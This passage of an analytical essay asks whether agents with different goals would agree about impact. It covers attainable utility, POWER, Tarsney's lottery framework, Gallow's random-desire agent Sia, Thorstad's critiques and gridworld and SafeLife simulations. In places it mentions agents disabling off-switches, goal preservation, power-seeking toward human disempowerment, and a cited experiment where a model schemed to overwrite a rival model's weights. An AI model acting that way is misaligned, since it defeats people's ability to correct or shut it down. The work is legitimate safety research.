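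Turner's other answer was that his goals score observations, not the physical state of the world. A random goal might reward blue pixels in a camera image. If someone paints part of a wall yellow, the robot can point its camera elsewhere, so its attainable utilities barely change. The arrangement of the air matters only if the camera can detect it.

That helps a good deal, but the choice of camera then determines which goals count. Krakovna had considered blurring an agent's perception so that it could not tell one arrangement of air from another, but she worried that some things people care about, such as a poisonous gas in the room, are also hard to perceive. A designer who makes the sensors detect the gas but not harmless draughts has used knowledge of what harms people.

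Krakovna later worked out, with Shah's help, when a measure gives the same answer at different levels of detail. Suppose people care whether there is a vase in the room but not what colour it is. If the goals distinguish only "vase" from "no vase", we can add colours to the description without changing any goal's score, and repainting a green vase blue has no impact. But if we start from the detailed description and choose goals at random, many of them will score green higher than blue, so repainting the vase will change how well they can be achieved. Krakovna concluded that AUP gives the same answer at every relevant level of detail only if its goals use the coarsest description that still records everything people care about. Finding that description requires some knowledge of human preferences.

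So choosing a goal distribution involves choosing how to divide up the world. A reader of *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* similarly argued that if an agent knows one part of the world in detail and another only vaguely, the detailed part will seem to contain more outcomes, and more relabelled goals will favour going there. Turner agreed, and said he had only the start of a theory of which changes in detail leave his results intact.

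Suppose a geologist distinguishes 40 kinds of stone but lumps all plants together, and a botanist distinguishes 40 kinds of plant but lumps all stones together. A bridge could lead to a quarry or to a forest. If each gives an independent random value to every kind of thing in their own vocabulary, 40 in 41 of the geologist's goals favour the quarry and 40 in 41 of the botanist's favour the forest, even though both use the same rule and see the same landscape. An alien's vocabulary could differ from ours much more than these two differ from each other.

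### Can a value-free measure be useful?

Shah thought these difficulties reflected a general conflict. In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he wrote that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. In his terms, an objective measure does not depend on human values, a safe one rules out every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the AI system accomplish something. A penalty so high that the system never acts is objective and safe but not useful. Shah pointed out that such a penalty would still satisfy every item on Turner's list of desirable properties except the requirement that impact be a natural kind.

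He also used the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. People could have valued human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values must treat the program the same in both cases, so it must either forbid something harmless in our world or permit a catastrophe in the other.

Turner could answer that humans losing their superiority at Go would be value impact, which he never expected a measure of power to detect. But such a measure would provide a narrower kind of safety than Shah asked for, and Turner later said that Shah's three requirements were about right.

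Krakovna sided with Shah when Daniel Filan interviewed her on AXRP in May 2021. Filan compared a butterfly whose wings change all the weather on Earth a year later with someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city. He asked what distinguishes the two cases, other than that people care about one more than the other. Krakovna answered that an impact measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful.

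Attainable utility offers an answer to Filan's question. Nobody can tell what the butterfly will do to the weather, so the butterfly changes no one's expectations, while the hurricane predictably ruins the plans of city residents with many different goals. The answer works less well for an agent that could calculate the butterfly's effects and cared about the exact movements of the air, because that agent might find the two events equally important.

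On the podcast, Krakovna mentioned an example from Stuart Armstrong in which a robot's shortest path would knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill could matter if it is some special kind of water. She was not sure how much she liked the example, but it isolates the problem because the physical event is nearly the same in both cases. Replying to a version of the example, Turner argued that spilling the bucket would disturb the prospects of most randomly chosen goals, so an AUP agent would walk around it, and that this does little harm if nobody cares about the bucket.

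This argument is reasonable as a case for safety, at least where detours require little extra effort. It is less convincing as an account of what impact means, because the robot would treat an ordinary spill as a substantial impact and the pool's owner would not.

Krakovna did not think it was a serious defect for an impact measure to depend on human values. She thought preferences could enter through the description of the world, the weights on different options, or both. A measure that used some information about people might still be easier to build than a complete account of what they want, and a separate term for impact might make the system's reward easier to interpret. These are sensible reasons for an engineer to use a measure that includes human preferences, but Turner's aliens and automata would have no reason to use one.

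### Restrictions that could restore agreement

An agent can have goals over action-observation histories in any computable environment, so a definition of impact meant for all such environments must restrict goals in a way that makes sense in each of them.

Turner later studied goals that depend only on certain features of a state. In one of his examples, an agent can go left to reach either of two places, or right to reach any of three. If a goal can assign each place its own score, his theorem guarantees only that at least half of the relabelled versions of any goal favour going right. Here, a coarser description strengthens the agreement. If goals depend only on the shape drawn on the floor, and the left side has only triangles while the right side has a circle and a star, at least two-thirds of the relabelled versions favour going right.

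The agreement can also vanish when goals depend on coarser descriptions of states. If goals can score only whether the agent is alive or dead, half of the relabelled goals favour survival and half favour death, even in a world where goals over complete states would favour survival by 1,000 to 1.

Whether agents want more or less of a feature also matters. Turner considered a system that learns to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. He reasoned that if any weight is positive, a good enough learner will gather that resource and try to stay in the game. If every weight is negative, it will throw its resources away and then have no reason to avoid losing. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, 7 in 8 sets of weights include a positive one when there are three resources, and 1,023 in 1,024 do when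 there are ten.

This restriction does not refer to human values, and it is close to "almost any agent" in Turner's definition. But it takes its list of resources from the game's designers, who chose minerals and gas because players can use them to win. Computable environments do not generally come with such a list. Anyone who compiled one by asking what is useful for most goals would already need to know which goals to count.

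A better justification for ignoring most of the log may come from a limit shared by humans, aliens and machines. An agent is smaller than the world it is part of, so it cannot perceive or remember all of that world. It cannot base its choices on the position of every atom, and it usually cannot read the traces its past actions have left in the air. Turner noted that reversible laws alone do not make instrumental convergence disappear if the agent cannot observe the complete state.

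In some worlds, even a complete description of the present doesn't determine the past. In the Game of Life, a grid with a single live cell becomes empty at the next step, and an empty grid stays empty, so nobody could tell from the result which came before. A thinking pattern in the grid might do many things that left no trace. Counting states of the grid might therefore favour the pattern's survival, whereas counting exact states of a reversible world could end in Ofer's tie.

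The limits of agents explain why their goals use coarse descriptions, but agents with different senses can use different descriptions. An alien that smelled gases and could not see colours would describe the room with the vase quite differently from the vase's human owner. Both would probably count their own destruction as a loss, because most descriptions with any detail distinguish more futures for a living agent than for a dead one. They would have less reason to agree about a repainted vase or a leaking gas pipe, because their senses determine whether each would notice a change in its options.

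## Whether power can be ranked without knowing the goals

Suppose humans, aliens and machines all agree on how to divide the world into possible outcomes. To say whether an event has changed an agent's power, they still have to compare the agent's position before and after the event. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asked how far anyone can do this without knowing what the agent wants. His framework is more general than the one behind the symmetry theorems. It has no discount rate, and agents care only about where they end up.

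### Power as a range of lotteries

An agent in this framework moves through a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines it, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and decision theorists call the list of these probabilities a lottery. For example, a person may be able to phone a taxi firm that is always on time or one that is on time for 70% of trips. By choosing between the firms at random, with suitable odds, they can also get any probability of punctuality between 70% and 100%. Tarsney identifies an agent's power with the range of lotteries it can choose from.

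A goal gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected value. Because the goal is unknown, Tarsney draws it at random, with three conditions. Swapping values between outcomes must not change a goal's probability, every region in the space of possible goals must have nonzero probability, and complete indifference must have zero probability. Many distributions meet these conditions, and Tarsney wanted results that hold for all of them.

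He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Tarsney compares ranges of lotteries in four ways. The last column of the table shows what his results imply for an event that moves an agent from the larger range to the smaller one.

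| When one range is larger than another | Which range random agents choose | If an event replaces the larger range with the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: it contains the other | The larger, more often than not | Nobody gains and some agents lose |
| Interiority: it contains the other with room to spare in every direction | The larger, with probability 1 | Every agent loses, unless it is indifferent to everything |
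| Permuted inclusion: it contains a relabelled copy of the other | The larger, at least as often | Some may gain, but at least as many lose |
| Permuted interiority: it contains a relabelled copy with room to spare | The larger, more often than not | Some may gain, but more lose |

Inclusion doesn't help much in predicting what an agent will choose, because many agents may have no use for the extra lotteries. But it is a good guide to the direction of an impact. Maria could do anything with a working car that she can do without one, so nobody in her position gains when the battery dies.

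Interiority comes closest to matching Turner's phrase "almost any agent". If the agent's best lottery in the smaller range lies strictly inside the larger range, the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more without leaving the larger range. This works for every goal except indifference. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power could expand an agent's range in this way, but warns that assuming a resource helps with *any* end requires a good deal of idealisation.

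If outcomes can be relabelled when comparing power, agents no longer all prefer the option that gives more power. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can accept a lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, or go on to choose between two other lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the single lottery into the first of the pair, so the pair gives more power by permuted inclusion. But every agent that prefers A to B wants the single lottery, and half of all random agents have that preference.

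The stronger relations apply well to death. A dead agent can't influence anything, so it has only one lottery left. If it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival is better by inclusion, and usually by interiority too. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it, so information never shrinks its range of lotteries. Both arguments depend on what counts as part of an outcome. If the agent's knowledge counts, free information can remove an option, because an agent that enjoys surprises can't regain its ignorance by ignoring what it has learned.

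### Two travel agencies

Most choices involve giving up some possibilities to get others, so neither option offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that a ranking that covers every such case cannot be even weakly convergent. His proof uses a pair of options like the following.

Two travel agencies send each customer to a mountain, a lake, a desert or a city. Veto Travel lets the customer cross off one destination and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. Favourite Travel lets the customer name one destination, which gets a probability of 1/2, and gives each of the others 1/6. The table shows how well three customers can expect to do with each agency.

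| Customer | Veto Travel | Favourite Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Happy anywhere except the desert | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy only at the lake | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Values the four places at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Agents like the first customer, which Tarsney calls "easy to please", most want the power to rule out a few bad outcomes. "Hard to please" agents like the second customer want the power to make a few good outcomes more likely.

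Relabelling the destinations does not settle which agency gives more power, because both agencies treat all four alike. A customer who is happy anywhere except one destination prefers Veto Travel, whichever destination that is, and a customer who is happy at only one prefers Favourite Travel. In the votes that Turner and his co-authors used to define "most", every relabelled version of the first customer would vote for Veto Travel and every version of the second for Favourite Travel. The overall result depends on how many customers are easy to please, which we can't work out from the agencies alone.

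A numerical score does not help either. Tarsney considers a score that takes the highest probability an agent in a given position could give to each event (any set of outcomes), then averages these probabilities over all events. Both agencies score 31/48, or about 0.65. They also tie on average attainable utility, at 0.6, if the values are independent and uniformly random. But a tie is misleading if almost all customers are easy to please, because almost all of them will choose Veto Travel. By Tarsney's theorem, any other score that ranks every pair of positions also fails for some goal distribution. He concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles alone will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what random agents choose.

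Suppose Veto Travel adopts its rival's rules. The first customer loses 1/6, the second gains 1/6 and the third is unaffected. All three could work out the whole table and still disagree about whether the customers had lost power.

### Close to total control

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants. Falling slightly short of absolute power makes little difference. If an agent can give any outcome a probability of at least 99% and values its favourite outcome at 1, its attainable utility is at least 0.99.

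Agents would therefore agree that losing total control is bad, but they could still disagree about how bad it is. Suppose a third agency lets customers choose their destination, then starts picking one of the four at random with equal probability. The chance of getting a destination they like falls from 1 to 3/4 for the customer who dislikes only the desert, and from 1 to 1/4 for the customer who likes only the lake, a loss three times as large.

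Tarsney expects his results to be less informative in a world like the present one, where nobody comes close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and can mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. This limits predictions about choices, but it applies less to events. People who choose a career give up some possibilities for others, while a theft or an illness can remove possibilities without adding any. Inclusion can rank many events of that kind, but not a job transfer to another city, which opens some possibilities and closes others.

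Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza. If one friend becomes stubborn, the others lose that power, even though their own abilities haven't changed. When agents want different things and won't defer, he expects power to be at least partly rivalrous. Such agents could agree that an event had shifted power but disagree about whether the shift was good.

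### Desires drawn at random

Stronger assumptions about goals give more definite odds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. He gives a random value to each way the whole world could go. The values are independent, have the same average, and are distributed symmetrically around it. Sia can also care about what she does, so reaching the lake by bus and reaching it by train are different worlds with unrelated values.

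This symmetry around the average rules out a population in which most agents are easy to please. If Gallow's agents cared only about their destination, exactly half would prefer each travel agency. Similarly, he proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, random desires are equally likely to favour either one.

With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be best. Suppose two actions have certain results and a third could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. If the values of all these worlds follow the same bell curve, each certain action is best for about 36% of desires and the uncertain one for about 28%. The uncertain action's expected value is the average of four unrelated values, so it is usually closer to the middle. Gallow describes this as a bias towards leaving less to chance.

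He also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If her desires are random, the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she has a nine in ten chance of waiting.

The third bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either accept a change that would make her choose A over B, or keep her desires and choose for herself. There are three possible results: A with changed desires, A with her present desires, and B with her present desires. If their values are independent and come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the more general idea that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. The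 question matters for impact because an agent whose desires have changed may no longer regard the change as a loss.

Gallow's results are biases rather than guarantees, because he allows Sia to have any desires. With three actions available, each has at least a 25% chance of being the one she chooses. An action can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Gallow gives the example of someone picking a number between one and a billion. People favour round numbers, so 500,000,000 is more likely than 456,034, but both are unlikely. He found no general bias towards resources, better technology or greater intelligence. Improving her own intelligence may even leave more to chance, since Sia cannot predict what she would choose afterwards.

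One of his examples also shows that two agents can want the same thing, be in the same position and still disagree about an event. Sia wants only paperclips. An infallible predictor has given her 100 if it predicted that she would hand one back. It will tell her its prediction before she decides whether to hand one back, unless she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid finding out.

A Sia who reconsiders at each stage would refuse to hand back a paperclip once she knew the prediction, because refusing could no longer affect what she had received. The predictor would have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she stays ignorant, she hands one back, because doing so is evidence that the predictor gave her paperclips. She therefore gives up the 90 to stay ignorant and ends with 9. A Sia who can commit to a plan hands one back whatever she hears and ends with 99. Learning the prediction would make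 the first Sia lose 99 paperclips and the second lose none. So agents may also need to share a way of making decisions before they can agree about impact.

### A reply about first moves

One reader of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that the decisions in it included nothing like gaining resources or improving technology. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, in which an agent acts a million times. The agent can change a number by 0.01 at each step, or spend the first step on better technology and then change a number by 0.1 at each later step. The reader expected the vast majority of random goals to favour the technology.

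Gallow replied that two biases would work in opposite directions. More plans might begin with the technology, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. He was confident only that any two complete plans were equally likely to be preferred.

The reader answered, correctly, that equal odds between any two plans tell us little about first moves. If one plan begins without the technology and ten begin with it, all eleven plans can have equal odds while ten in eleven goals favour starting with the technology. The reader also suggested removing both of Gallow's biases by making the world predictable and keeping the number of actions the same with or without the technology.

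In that version, the case for technology depends on whether similar outcomes have similar values. Suppose a robot can move a lamp one centimetre to the left or right, or fit a better motor at no cost and move it ten centimetres either way. If the values of the four final positions are unrelated, the motor is better for half of the possible goals. If the lamp's value rises steadily in one direction, every agent that cares about the lamp wants the motor.

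Other readers objected to Gallow's assumption that values are independent, because worlds that share features should have related values. Gallow agreed that the way he assigned probabilities to desires was the right part of his argument to challenge, and asked what distribution his critics would use instead. Related values make it easier to agree that greater control matters. But agents would also need to agree on which outcomes are similar, and the geologist and the botanist disagreed about stones and plants.

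### Useful to have and worth seeking

Bostrom's thesis claims that certain means would be useful for many goals, and that many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow accepts versions of the first claim but denies that the second follows from it. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

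Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the two claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He adds a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of these means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

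The argument for agreement depends on something like Goal Realization and on agents being intelligent enough to recognise it, but not on either claim about pursuit. Someone who would never rob a bank still knows what they could do with the money, and would think it a very big deal if the bank failed and they lost their savings.

In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, Sia is much more likely to play than to take the safe option if she commits to plans. Yet under most random desires, dying would still be bad news, since surviving would at least let her take the safe option next time. So she can choose to risk her life while agreeing with other agents that losing it matters.

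Tarsney considers agents with an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. If the dislike could be strong enough, we could never be certain that an agent would choose the more powerful position. This matters less for impact, because events can give or remove power without anyone seeking it. Appointing a monk to office would change his prospects even if he had refused to campaign for it.

Thorstad's criticisms of the informal case for catastrophe also mostly concern the pursuit of power. His 2026 paper examines the argument that people will build misaligned systems, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view, and that these systems will seize power. He notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. The argument works only if systems care far too little about disempowering humanity or far too much about something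 else. He doubts that known training failures show this, because many involve very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. A single conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act, but even a system that was certain to act well could recognise a change in power.

Svarc makes a similar point about degree in *Defending Alignment*. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Svarc was criticising an earlier paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who replied that they had never claimed to prove disaster and needed convergence to lower the probability of a good outcome by only a few percentage points. They also cited experiments in which leading models schemed, including one model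 that planned to replace a competing model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) with its own.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that some traditional arguments for convergence may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals. They suggest assuming more about its environment. AI systems might live in hostile conditions, where people constantly replace them with better models, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals. They argue that a desire for power or self-preservation would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. The same assumption could support the claim that agents would agree about impact, because a threat that blocks most goals matters even to agents with no goals in common. But it would show only that agents agree in those conditions.

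A shared resource can have the same effect. Thorstad describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the universe consists of regions full of bits, each unspent, spent or disordered. An agent gains a unit of energy by disordering an unspent bit, and can use a unit to restore a spent bit. It values unspent bits, possibly more in some regions than in others. An agent that does not value the region where humans live will disorder the unspent bits there and use the energy elsewhere.

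Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and points out that designers could simply make the agent care a lot about the human region. The model is more useful as an example of agreement about impact. Suppose an accident disorders all the unspent bits in a region without releasing any usable energy. An agent that values the region loses something it cares about, while an agent that doesn't value it still loses fuel it could have used elsewhere. Both agree that the accident is bad because all their projects run on the same fuel.

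### Criticisms that also affect agreement

Thorstad's Dreamland Problem applies directly to measuring impact by POWER. He replaces the single shutdown state in Turner's building with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The robot can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, going there is optimal for most relabelled goals.

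Thorstad says Turner and his co-authors could accept this result, but then designers could neutralise dangerous systems by telling them about Dreamland. Turner's team could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but it gives up the method of counting states that made shutdown look bad.

The figures for impact are just as odd. With independent, uniformly random rewards, a robot in the room R1 has a POWER of 2/3, while in a Dreamland of 98 states it would have a POWER of 98/99. Locking the robot in Dreamland would therefore count as a large gain in power, even though it could never affect anything outside again. Inclusion avoids this fault by leaving the two positions unranked, since each lets the robot reach places that the other does not.

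Thorstad's objection to relabelling also partly applies here. He imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of swapping the values of these four acts would favour a crime, but that gives us no reason to expect the person to commit one. Similarly, the share of relabelled goals that an event harms may be a poor estimate of the share of real agents it harms. Interiority avoids this problem, because when an event shrinks an agent's range in every direction, we don't need to know how common each goal is.

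The meaning of "useful" needs settling too. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. Bostrom wrote of raising the chances that an agent achieves its goal. Maria is certain to reach the beach by car or by bus, so by that standard the dead battery doesn't affect her. Her attainable utility still falls, because she cares about arriving sooner. Two observers who knew everything about her morning could disagree about the breakdown's impact because they had different ideas of what promotes a goal.

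Gallow argues that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's own ends effectively and without cost, then power is useful to everyone by definition. But we cannot tell what would give Sia power until we know her ends. A human and a Pebblehoarder could both say that impact is a change in power but mean changes in different things.

Defining power by the number of options avoids that problem, but Gallow points out that a longer menu takes more effort to choose from and may make other people resentful. Tarsney's framework can include these drawbacks in the outcomes, but then the longer menu may no longer contain all the options on the shorter one. In the travel agency example, if power is the ability to get what one wants, Veto Travel's change of rules reduces the first customer's power and increases the second's. If power is a range of lotteries, the old and new ranges can't be ranked against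 each other, and both customers can agree on that without agreeing about whether anything important has happened.

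## Evidence from simulations

In a small simulated world, a computer can calculate how well an agent could achieve any goal from any position. Researchers can therefore choose goals at random and check whether one event changes how well the agent could achieve all of them. They first did this to test AUP, Turner's penalty for changing attainable utilities.

### Gridworlds with one thing to spoil

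Turner's first tests, in 2018, used seven gridworlds, boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In most, the agent had to reach a target square without causing some harm, such as breaking a vase, running over a dog or pushing a block irreversibly into a corner. Each auxiliary goal was to bring about one particular arrangement of the board. AUP did well when the agent could plan ahead. A version that learned by trial and error struggled with the dog and with an off-switch, because it could not compare the results of waiting for more than one step. Turner relayed a complaint that such easy tests proved little.

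*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) used random goals, 30 of them in the standard setting. Each goal gave every state of the board a random reward between 0 and 1. In three of the five tasks, the agent had a target square to reach, and it failed if it pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a pacing human or disabled its own off-switch, respectively. Passing the off-switch task meant accepting shutdown and missing the target. In the fourth task, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and failed if it then put the vase back. In the fifth, it had to leave alone a pallet that was on its way to a human.

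The simulations also tested Krakovna's relative reachability, which counts only how much less reachable each state is than it would have been if the agent had never acted.

| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
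| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

Relative reachability failed the off-switch task because it penalizes only losses, and an agent that avoids shutdown loses nothing. It failed the vase task because it compares outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and in that case the vase would have broken. An intact vase therefore kept counting as a difference, so the agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. The last two rows show that AUP fails in the same ways when it shares those features. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tasks with AUP's design choices, so the table is not evidence that random goals measure impact better than reachable states do. But the off-switch task does show that the two measures define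 impact differently, because AUP counts a gain in power as an impact and relative reachability does not.

The crate result bears most on agreement, because five random goals were enough to detect the push. Turner and colleagues took this as a sign that attainable utilities are correlated across goals. But the goals don't need to have much in common for this to happen. Suppose the push leaves a patient agent with half of the arrangements it could otherwise have reached. The best arrangement for each random goal has a one in two chance of being in the lost half, so the chance that all five remain reachable is only 1/32.

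The same count would apply to an irreversible change that nobody minds, such as repainting a vase. The designers put one possible side effect on each board and chose ones that people would care about. The tests therefore show that random goals can be used to detect such a side effect, but not that they can be used to distinguish it from many trivial ones.

The auxiliary goals also agreed in one case because of an accident of the design. Reaching the target square ended the episode, after which the agent could earn no reward for any auxiliary goal. The measure therefore counted finishing the task as a total loss for every auxiliary goal, and when the designers set the penalty's weight above 1, the agent never finished.

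### One auxiliary goal in the Game of Life

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a much larger world, SafeLife, a video game built on Conway's Game of Life with billions of possible states. The player is a piece that walks around the grid creating and destroying cells, rather than one of the thinking patterns that Turner had imagined in the Game of Life.

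The tasks rewarded the player for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green cells did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from the arrangement they would have reached undisturbed. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

There were too many states for the agent to learn goals that gave each state its own random reward, so it explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty. The main baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no penalty.

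| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | equal |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Another baseline penalised every cell that differed from its starting state. It did less damage than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changed without the player's action, but it also earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changed by itself, this baseline usually earned nothing.

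Turner and colleagues suspected that one auxiliary goal was enough because destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for a wide range of goals. This is a testable version of Turner's "common currency" of power, and the evidence for it is mixed. They also tried a second kind of auxiliary goal, a random weighting of the points in a shrunken image of the screen. Using it removed 48% of PPO's side effects in the last task but almost none when the player had to remove cells. If the same events changed attainable utility for nearly all goals, the choice of goal should have mattered less.

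AUP did poorly with four or eight auxiliary goals, which surprised Turner and colleagues, since more goals should have helped or at least done no harm. The agent may have misjudged how well it could achieve some of these goals, because it found more complicated ones harder to learn. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the problem was that the goals disagreed or that the agent had learned some of them badly. Nor did anyone establish what the single number used as a goal represented. A network that compresses scenes from the Game of Life may well track living patterns, in which case the goal was less arbitrary than it sounds.

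Later work has moved away from random goals. In his 2022 thesis, Turner recast the problem as a game in which a person tells an AI system its goal only after it has begun to act. Until then, the system does best by keeping its expected performance high over the plausible goals, so somebody has to decide which goals are plausible. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* identifies three weaknesses in the original AUP: designers must compute attainable utilities for every auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and they get no guarantee about how often things go wrong. The paper's 2026 method is more practical because it limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. However, its scores no longer have to relate to power, and someone must first decide which outcomes are undesirable.

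### Where POWER is highest

AUP's tests measured whether an agent behaved well. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* and two earlier essays in the same series, Harris and Suo (2022) instead computed POWER for every position in a gridworld, using independent, uniformly random rewards.

On a board of nine squares, the centre has the most POWER, then the edges, then the corners. One can check this by hand for a very impatient agent, which cares only about its next square. The best of n random rewards averages n/(n + 1). From a corner the agent can stay or make two moves, so it has three options and a POWER of 3/4. It has four options from an edge, for a POWER of 4/5, and five from the centre, for 5/6.

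Another simulation used a maze of 31 squares. With a discount rate of 0.01, junctions had the most POWER and dead ends the least, and their location in the maze hardly mattered. With a discount rate of 0.99, POWER was highest in a few squares near the middle of the maze. Moving an agent from an outlying junction to a central corridor could therefore lower its POWER if it is impatient and raise it if it is patient.

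These simulations illustrate the theory and match the ordinary idea that a crossroads offers more options than a cul-de-sac. But the map of POWER follows from the maze, the discount rate and the uniformly random rewards, so the simulations are not independent evidence about the goals real agents have.

### Two agents with unrelated goals

Harris and Suo then put two agents, a "human" and an "AI", in the same world. The human learns the best behaviour for each of its possible goals while the AI moves at random. The AI then learns the best response to that behaviour, but the human never adapts. This setup represents a machine that learns far faster than people do. Each agent's POWER is an average over many pairs of goals.

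When the two agents always had the same goal, their POWER was the same in every position. When their goals were unrelated, positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other, and on the nine-square board the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5. This correlation rose to zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2, although that threshold depends on how one mixes shared and unrelated goals. The table gives the correlations in the maze for unrelated goals.

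| Discount rate | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (impatient) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (patient) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made patient agents more opposed, but it made impatient agents slightly less opposed because both lost options when they stood side by side. The AI had the most POWER where it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had little POWER there. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9. If the AI moved towards the mouth of the corridor, both agents could agree that power had shifted, though the AI would gain from the shift and the human would lose.

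Harris and Suo thought it remarkable that the agents were opposed even when they could walk through each other. This happens because each state in the model is a pair of positions with its own random reward, so the human's goals are partly about where the AI stands. If each agent cared only about its own square and they could share squares, neither could affect the other, and the correlation over all 961 pairs of positions would be exactly zero. Real people do care where others are, but probably less than they care where they are themselves. A different goal distribution could therefore remove the conflict without any change to the maze.

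### Empowerment in language-model agents

Another measure, empowerment, appears to avoid the choice of goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens later. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. In the centre of the nine-square board, an agent can reach five possible next squares, so it has about 2.3 bits of empowerment over one step. In a corner it can reach three, which gives about 1.6 bits. Some AI safety researchers proposed in 2016 that a system with less empowerment would cause smaller side effects.

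To measure empowerment, someone still has to decide how many steps to look ahead and which results count as different. Turner objects in his thesis that empowerment can jump when the number of steps changes. For example, a prisoner whose cell opens after ten steps has very little empowerment over nine steps and a lot over twenty. POWER also depends on how far ahead an agent looks, but it changes gradually with the discount rate.

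*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much control such agents exercise in practice. It estimates how much knowing an agent's action, in addition to the current state, improves predictions of a later state. In text, "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a method that counts strings treats them as two. The paper's algorithm, EELMA, uses a neural network that learns to represent such descriptions in similar ways. Which states count as the same therefore depends on what the network learns, and in the proofs about POWER, that choice could determine whether agents agree.

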